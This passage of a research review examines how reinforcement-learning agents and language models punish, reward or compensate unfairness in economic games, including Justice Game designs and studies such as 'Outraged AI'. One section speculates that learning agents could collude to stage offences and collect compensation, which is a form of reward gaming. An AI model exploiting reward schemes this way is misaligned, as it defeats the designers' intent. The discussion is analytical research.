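| The group's average reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Their own reward with inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
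| Conflict-aware gradients | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Harvest, inequity-averse agents were slightly more equal, but they collected much less. In all three games, the worst-off agents did better under the new method than under the others. Kim and Sycara also prove that individual returns converge to the group's average, provided that conflicts between the two gradients keep recurring, but they concede that this may not hold in practice.

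Without payments, making agents' rewards equal can greatly reduce their total. In Kim and Sycara's version of the Coin Game, 15 of every 16 coins are green, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour still earns 1 and takes 2 from that agent. If each agent takes only its own colour, green earns 15 and red earns 1. Green can equalise their rewards by letting red take 3.5 of the 15 green coins, which leaves each agent with 4.5. A direct payment of 7 points from green to red would leave each with 8. These figures are for agents that collect every coin, but they suggest that training agents to step aside can waste reward that restitution would preserve.

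### Whether gifts count towards fairness

Kim and Sycara leave gifts out when they measure fairness. Lupu and Precup include them, and according to Kim and Sycara, *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest* does too. This choice can change which outcomes count as fair. If one agent in Cleanup collects 100 apples while the other only cleans the river and receives gifts worth 40, the cleaner's total is 0 without gifts and 40 with them.

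| What the measure counts | Harvester | Cleaner | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Apples and zero-sum gifts | 60 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Apples and gifts from a separate budget | 100 | 40 | 0.21 |

The agents behave the same way in the first two rows. If the points stand for money, the second row is correct, because the cleaner is 40 better off. If they are only a training signal, the cleaner has no more apples than before. Kim and Sycara take the latter view, arguing that an agent that spends its time cleaning never receives the reward the task was meant to provide. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) similarly notes that agents in gifting research transfer numerical rewards to each other, not tangible resources they need for a task.

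Counting gifts can also make a group look less fair. Early in training, Lupu and Precup's zero-sum agents gave away more points than they gathered, and measured equality was very low until gifting declined.

### Redistribution learned by machines and tested on people

Three projects each used reinforcement learning to train a planner that manages a group of human players. The players could free-ride, and each planner learned a different way to deal with those who did.

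*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Köster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an investment game in which players with unequal endowments chose how much to put into a common fund. A reinforcement learning planner learned how to pay the fund back to win players' votes. It paid players according to the share of their endowment they contributed, which reduced the initial inequality, and it gave free riders little. Most players preferred its scheme to the human-designed ones it competed against.

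In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) used a planner that could only recommend making or breaking links between players in a network and had no money to distribute. It moved defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, whereas earlier strategies had separated them from cooperators. By the end, the cooperation rate was 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed.

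In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Köster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) again studied how to distribute money. A planner trained by deep reinforcement learning allocated resources from a shared pool to players, who could return some with interest or keep everything. The planner temporarily allocated less to people who kept too much, and was more generous when the pool was fuller. The surplus was larger and more equally distributed than under the simpler rules tested. The researchers then used what the planner had learned to write a simpler rule that they could explain, and players preferred that rule.

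We cannot tell from the 2022 planner whether sanctioning free riders or paying contributors mattered more, because it divided a fixed fund and each coin it withheld from a free rider went to somebody else. The network planner is evidence that a defector may start cooperating without being fined, but it worked by changing the defector's neighbours, which players in a two-person game cannot do.

### How agents could stage losses

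Free compensation gives both the offender and the victim a reason to let the offences continue. In the Justice Game, a 9/1 split followed by compensation leaves A and B each $4 better off than an even split would, while whoever funds the compensation loses $8 a round. Two learners rewarded only with money could reach the 9/1 split by trial and error, without communicating or planning to cheat.

Paying B less does not solve the problem. If the fund raises B only to $5, B gains nothing directly from the unfair split, but the pair collects $14 instead of $10. A could pass part of the extra $4 to B to keep the arrangement going. Restitution removes this joint gain because all the money comes from A, although an overpaid victim still has a reason to find offences. In the prisoner's dilemma contract, a payment between 1 and 2 deters the offender without giving the victim that reason.

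Learned payments have already shown one such weakness. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO harvester from Cleanup with scripted partners. At several points in its training, the harvester paid much more to a partner that cleared waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses. They suggest that the partner it trained with had stopped missing, so the network lost the ability to tell misses from cleaning. A partner that was still learning might have learned to collect the payment without cleaning. Nobody has shown learners staging losses in this way, and the games above gave them little opportunity.

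### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have let reinforcement learners choose between compensating a victim and punishing an offender. Lupu and Precup's agents came closest, since they could both give to others and tag them, but they could not direct gifts to a victim or tags at an offender. Zheng and colleagues studied Q-learners in the ultimatum game, where the offender was real and could learn, but the responder could only accept or reject the offer.

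A repeated Justice Game could fill the gap. A would choose a split between 5/5 and 9/1, B would choose a response, and both would learn from the results. Each agent could play both roles and store separate values for each, as in Zheng and colleagues' design. The table shows what B would do, and what A would learn, if each cared only about money and B considered only the current round.

| B's options after a 9/1 split | B's most profitable choice | What A learns |
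|---|---|---|
| Accept, or pay $1 to punish | Accept | To keep $9 |
| Accept, punish, or receive compensation from outside | Compensation | To keep $9 |
| Accept, or restore equity | Equity | Nothing, since A ends with $5 either way |
| Accept, or reverse the shares | Reverse | To divide evenly |

Real learners could depart from these calculations, so the experiment would be worth running. A patient B might learn to give up some of its own reward to punish, as patient responders learned to reject low offers. If it could also choose compensation, it might never learn what effect punishment has. Researchers would need to force each response occasionally, as Tran and Yu did with price wars, to distinguish a learner that has learned to avoid punishing from one that has hardly tried it.

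The experiment would need to vary the available options and their prices separately. One version would offer only punishment, another only compensation, and a third both, with equity and reversal added later. The price of punishment should change while the price of compensation stays fixed, which none of the experiments on human observers did. The money for compensation could come from outside, from the offender or from a third learner, C. If C is rewarded only for the money it keeps and never meets the others again, it will not pay for any of the options, so some versions would have to reward it for narrowing the gap or for raising B's income.

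To test whether a response restores the outcome, researchers would check whether B ends the round with at least $5 and whether A and B end up equal. To test its effect on later behaviour, they could have the game cancel B's response in a random tenth of rounds, let the split stand, and compare A's next offers after cancelled and completed responses. They could then remove every response except accepting and see how long A stayed fair. If outside compensation kept B at $9 while A went on making 9/1 splits, it would restore the outcome without making A's offers fairer.

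## How language models respond to unfairness

A large language model is trained before it plays a game, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during play. Unlike the simple learner A from the opening section, a language-model agent keeps no running estimate of what each action earns. Earlier play can affect its choices only through the text in its prompt. If another player fines it 6 tokens, the next prompt may mention the fine, and that can change the model's next choice, but the effect lasts only as long as the fine remains in the prompt. Most of the experiments below therefore measure dispositions that the models acquired in training. Only games with several rounds, where each prompt includes a record of earlier play, can show the models adapting. Tran and Yu's pricing models were an exception because reinforcement learning changed their weights.

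### Punish or accept

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models with people, covering 4,068 model agents and 1,159 adults. In the main experiment, 1,017 people and 1,017 agents from each of four models played the observer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek's V3 answer directly. The other two models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, are *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

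Player A divided 30 points with player B and gave B between 10 and 15. The observer had 10 points and could either accept the split or pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce A's points to zero. B's share stayed the same either way. Each observer judged all 60 combinations of six splits and ten costs, which the researchers had fixed in advance, with a new pair of players each time.

The punishment is blunt, and the table shows its effects. The last column is calculated the same way as for Reject in the $10 game.

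| Split | If the observer accepts | If the observer punishes | Gap between A and B | A's unfairness stops paying when punishment is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:14 | A 16, B 14 | A 0, B 14 | Grows from 2 to 14 | 6% |
| 18:12 | A 18, B 12 | A 0, B 12 | Grows from 6 to 12 | 17% |
| 20:10 | A 20, B 10 | A 0, B 10 | Stays at 10, now in B's favour | 25% |

Punishing never makes A and B more equal, so an observer who wanted only equality would have no reason to pay for it.

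The models punished much more than people did. Liu and colleagues express the difference as an *odds ratio*, where the odds of punishing are the chance of punishing divided by the chance of accepting. Compared with people, the odds were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for R1. If a person would punish 40% of the time, o3-mini would punish 89% of the time.

The published figures for DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent. An odds ratio is the exponential of the coefficient in the statistical model, and the two numbers agree for the other three language models. V3's coefficient is 18.33, which implies an odds ratio of about 91 million, but the printed ratio is 8.4, which implies a coefficient of 2.13. A missing power of ten might explain part of the mismatch. Coefficients as large as 18 tend to appear when a group's answers are almost perfectly predictable, as they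 would be if V3 punished nearly every unfair split and hardly any fair one. Both numbers indicate that V3 punished more than people did, but neither reliably measures how much more.

People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing cost more. The models' punishment rates jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and stayed high, so they punished a theft of one point almost as often as a theft of five. Three models gave less weight to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

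As with rejection in the $10 game, a real offender would learn to take as much as possible if the punishment rate were low and the same for every unfair split. At a rate of 20%, A would average 12.8 points from a 16:14 split and 16 from 20:10, compared with 15 from an even split. Near-certain punishment makes every unfair split unprofitable, so the strictest models would deter A well, though they would take away all 16 of A's points after a 16:14 split, in which A stole only one.

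Liu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were closer to people than the other models were. On a measure combining the influence of emotion and cost on each decision, o3-mini was 4.7 units from the human average, R1 5.9, V3 8.9 and GPT-3.5 19.0. But R1 was no closer to people than GPT-3.5 in how often it punished, and R1 and V3 were equally similar to people in how emotions and choices varied together across splits and costs. The reasoning models were more like people mainly in how they responded to cost.

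The number of agents also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Each agent was one of the four models, prompted with a written description of a human participant that included the person's age, gender and scores on traits such as sensitivity to injustice. Testing a model with a thousand descriptions shows how its responses vary with the prompt, but doesn't provide a thousand independent subjects.

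### Asking about feelings

After seeing each split, and again after deciding, every observer rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. The models wrote their ratings as numbers. After unfair splits, their ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. Among unfair splits, more negative ratings were associated with more punishment. With cost held constant, the correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1 and −0.44 for V3, but only −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

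Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking for ratings, to find out whether the ratings affected the decisions. The published coefficients imply that asking about feelings roughly doubled the odds that people and o3-mini would punish, and multiplied the odds by about 5 for R1, 11 for V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. The effect on GPT-3.5 is so large that the model might punish less than people do without the question. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments with different human participants.

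The researchers see this as evidence that the models use something like emotion to decide. The experiment does not rule out that the models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, though the researchers argue that it does. A model that had learned from stories that angry people punish would behave the same way. Once the model has written "−80" for its feelings, punishment is the natural continuation. The model could also take the question about its feelings as a hint that the split is something to be upset about.

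To control for the act of reporting, one group of people solved small sums and marked the answers on the same grid that others used to report their feelings. The sums did not change how much they punished. The main results give this comparison only for people, so any extra question might have changed the models' choices. Even if that is ruled out, the experiment shows only that a rating in the text affects the next choice, not what state, if any, the model was in when it produced the rating.

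### The same game with other models

Models differ in how readily they punish unfairness. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same 60 decisions to five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished most and largely ignored the cost. Qwen-2.5, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely punished, no matter how unfair the split was or how little punishment cost.

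In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 punished about as often as people did, but in the larger study its odds of punishing were 35 times those of people. Zhou and colleagues had far fewer human participants and described their agents differently, with traits such as empathy, moral identity and extraversion. Either difference could matter, but such a large gap between two versions of one game is a reason not to treat any single punishment rate as a property of the model.

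*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) also found an almost all-or-nothing response, to a different offence: making a "Bayesian" judgement, which relies on statistical likelihood, instead of an egalitarian one. Participants could send up to 30 cents to a person who had made one of these judgements. People disapproved of the Bayesian judgement and punished it by sending less, using the whole range from 0 to 30 cents. Anthropic's Claude sent exactly 0 cents in every Bayesian trial and exactly 15 in every egalitarian one. OpenAI's GPT-4o also used only two amounts, but it did not use them to punish, and nearly always sent 15 cents whatever the person had done.

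More recent models may be less severe. *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in the punish-or-accept game. Moderately capable models punished more than people did, while the most capable ones were closer to people in their leniency. The human sample has the same size, average age and share of women as the one in *Outraged AI*, so it is probably the same 1,017 people. The three studies of this game also share several authors, and no independent team has yet confirmed the trend.

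The prompt is another reason for caution. Lei and colleagues told each agent to forget that it was an AI model and to make decisions that reflected its "Conscientiousness and Prosocial values". A model that read this as telling it to enforce fairness would punish more than one that read it as telling it to be kind. The difference between middling and capable models could therefore come partly from how they interpreted the prompt.

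Lei and colleagues also built a statistical model of how an agent's choices change over the 60 rounds. It gives each agent a "belief", a number for how strongly the agent holds to fairness. A stronger belief and a more unfair split both make punishment more likely, and the money earned so far can change the probability too. After each choice the belief changes by this rule:

new belief = old belief + η × (choice − predicted probability of punishing)

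The choice counts as 1 for punishing and 0 for accepting, and η sets the step size. If the formula predicts a 60% chance of punishing and the agent punishes, the error is 0.4. With η at 0.1, the belief rises by 0.04.

This rule resembles learner A's, except that its error is the difference between what the agent did and what the formula predicted, and does not depend on rewards. An agent that unexpectedly punishes becomes more likely to punish again, whether or not the punishment achieved anything. The belief is a number fitted to the choices, and nobody has located it inside a language model.

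### Reasoning, giving and punishing

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four models with reasoning versions from the same companies, running each game 100 times. In the third-party game, the model observes two players, B and C, and all three start with 100 points. B gains 30 points by making C lose 50, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. In the second-party game, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can again give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner.

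| Models without and with reasoning | Contributed in a public goods game | Punished for itself | Punished for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96%, 20% | 13%, 4% | 98%, 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100%, 2% | 100%, 74% | 100%, 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23%, 0% | 90%, 79% | 95%, 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 99%, 93% | Lower with reasoning | Higher with reasoning |

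The reasoning models were less generous in all four families. The paper's abstract also reports that reasoning reduced norm enforcement, but when the victim was someone else, it did so only in the OpenAI and Google models.

The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps before choosing whether to contribute. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence than the paired comparisons that reasoning makes a model less generous, but the researchers did not run the same test for punishment.

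GPT-4o punished in 98% of cases on another player's behalf but in only 13% on its own behalf. This resembles the early Justice Game finding that people punish more for others than for themselves, but the offences differed. The model's own partner had only failed to give, while in the other player's case B had taken something.

Even a certain sanction would not deter B in the third-party game, because losing 30 points leaves B with 100, the same as if B had taken nothing. At GPT-4o's rate of punishment, taking would still earn B 0.6 points on average, and at o1's rate, 12.3. C stays 50 points down whatever the observer does. The game can still show that an observer is willing to give up points to punish B.

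### Groups of models

When models play one another over several rounds, the offender is also a model and could respond to a sanction. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group could spend one token to reward another member with one token or to punish another member by taking away three. The prompts included the previous five rounds.

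The table compares some of the models with people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on which the researchers based the game.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
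| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Every model used reward more than punishment, unlike people, even though punishment was the more powerful tool. If all seven agents share one group, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by withholding 20. Removing that gain takes just under one punishment token from each of the other six agents, or more than two and a half reward tokens from each. But punishment destroys tokens and reward does not, so a model that gives weight to the group's earnings has a reason to prefer reward.

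These ratios don't show whether the rewards caused the cooperation. Models such as Llama may have contributed because of their training and then rewarded one another for doing what they would have done anyway. Finding out would require taking rewards away from the models that relied on them.

The reasoning models generally cooperated less, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group and never contributed that little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each because of the cost, so those results could easily change with more runs.

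*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested punishment by running the public goods game with and without it. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They played in groups of four for ten rounds, under the rules that Herrmann and colleagues used for students. In the human results chosen for comparison, punishment raised contributions in the last round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With punishment, the models' contributions fell at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

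The models differ less from people than those numbers suggest, because students in Muscat, Riyadh and Athens also contributed no more when they could punish. Like such groups, some of the models punished generous players more than selfish ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each extra token a player contributed was associated with 0.62 more punishment. If that figure is in punishment points, a player would lose about 1.9 tokens in fines for each token contributed, on top of the usual loss of 0.6 from contributing. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same tendency, while the largest model punished low contributors more.

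Students who punished contributors were partly taking revenge, but the models were not, since being punished in one round had almost no correlation with punishing in the next. Teo suggests that the models single out the most conspicuous contributor from the start. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round, so its later behaviour needs another explanation.

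Teo also changed the name of the sanction while keeping its effects the same. The table shows average contributions in the last round.

| Model size | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

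The overall comparison between playing with and without sanctions uses the "deduction" label. Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the sanction's cost, because harsher words did not consistently lower them. But the label mattered more than that conclusion allows. At 14 billion parameters, contributions varied by almost five tokens between labels, twice the largest fall in the overall comparison. At 7 billion, calling the sanction a "fee" turned the fall into a small rise. The program that extracted punishments from the models' answers also recorded a zero for any answer it could not parse, so some intended punishments may never have reached their targets, which would have weakened the threat.

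There is also little sign that these models adapted as people do. Without sanctions, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions drifted upwards on average at every model size. When a prompt stated what the others would contribute, the largest model raised its own contribution by about half a token for each token of theirs, much as people do. But its contributions did not decline over the rounds, and it did not cut them even when told that the round was the last.

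Other models react more to how others play. In a ten-round game run by Li and Shirado, GPT-4o contributed less and less when it shared a group with o1, and the decline was steeper in groups with more copies of o1. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more than they had at first. All-GPT-4o groups earned over five times as much as all-o1 groups. So a language model can change its behaviour in response to free riders within a single game, without any change to its weights. However, this game had no sanctions, so it does not show whether GPT-4o would respond to being fined.

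### What the menus leave out

None of the third-party tests above let a model compensate the victim. In the punish-or-accept game, B kept the same points whichever option the observer chose. When van Doorn and colleagues gave people a way to compensate, fewer of them punished. The current results don't show whether a model that punishes 98% of the time would also punish less if it could compensate the victim, or would ignore the new option.

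The rewards in *Corrupted by Reasoning* come closest to compensation, because they often went to contributors, the players who lose when others free-ride. But a model could also reward a contributor who had lost nothing, so a reward doesn't necessarily show that the model wanted to make up a loss. Ufeoshi and colleagues let models apologise with a payment, but the offender decides whether to pay, so their study doesn't show what a victim or an observer would choose.

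An older study, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023), gave models short stories in which one party had broken an agreement or harmed another. Crowdworkers and a language model wrote the stories, and the models being tested chose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment. Among the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger models gave more probability to the proportionate punishment. In versions without that training, the probability changed little with size, which suggests that the preference came from the training and not from size alone.

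The answers changed when the model could give open-ended responses. In nine conversations about punishment, based on three stories, an assistant running on GPT-3 recommended the lenient option seven times. Chan and colleagues held 36 conversations across all their games, and in 15 of them the assistant proposed something that was not among the listed options. Nine conversations are too few to establish a preference for leniency, but the extra proposals are a good reason to ask a model what it would do before showing it a list of options.

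A direct test would need only a small change to the punish-or-accept game. The observer could accept the split, or give up the same number of points either to cut A's share to zero or to raise B's share to match A's. Researchers could give some agents all three options and others only two, and include fair splits to identify models that give points away regardless of fairness. Qwen-2.5 would be useful to test because its low punishment rate might mean either that it gives no weight to B's outcome or that it avoids destroying points.

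### Familiar games and older models

These games are famous, and descriptions of them are probably in the models' training data. A model that recognises a game may reproduce what has been written about it, such as the finding that people punish unfairness in the third-party game or the textbook advice to contribute nothing in the public goods game. Li and Shirado did not announce how many rounds their repeated game would last, partly because a model might have learned from the literature that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story for Llama and o1-mini, and both behaved much as before. This makes it less likely that the standard wording caused the results, although a model could still recognise the game in the story.

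A stronger check would use unusual payoffs. If punishing A also took points from B, a model that had merely learned to punish unfairness would keep punishing, while one that cared about B would stop. Liu and colleagues suspect that their models were applying a learned rule. Their experiment already hints at this, since the models gave up points to punish even when doing so made the two players more unequal. However, a model that wanted retribution would have done the same.

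Most of the models are also old. The models Liu and colleagues tested came out between January 2024 and May 2025, and the 2026 study of Bayesian judgements used GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The newest models named here, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are both from 2025. The findings about reasoning come mostly from early reasoning models such as o1 and R1, and later ones may reason differently about other players. If the leniency that Lei and colleagues found in the most capable models is real, the severe punishment seen in earlier tests is a poor guide to how newer models behave. Running the ten models again with a neutral prompt would show how much of that leniency depends on the instructions.
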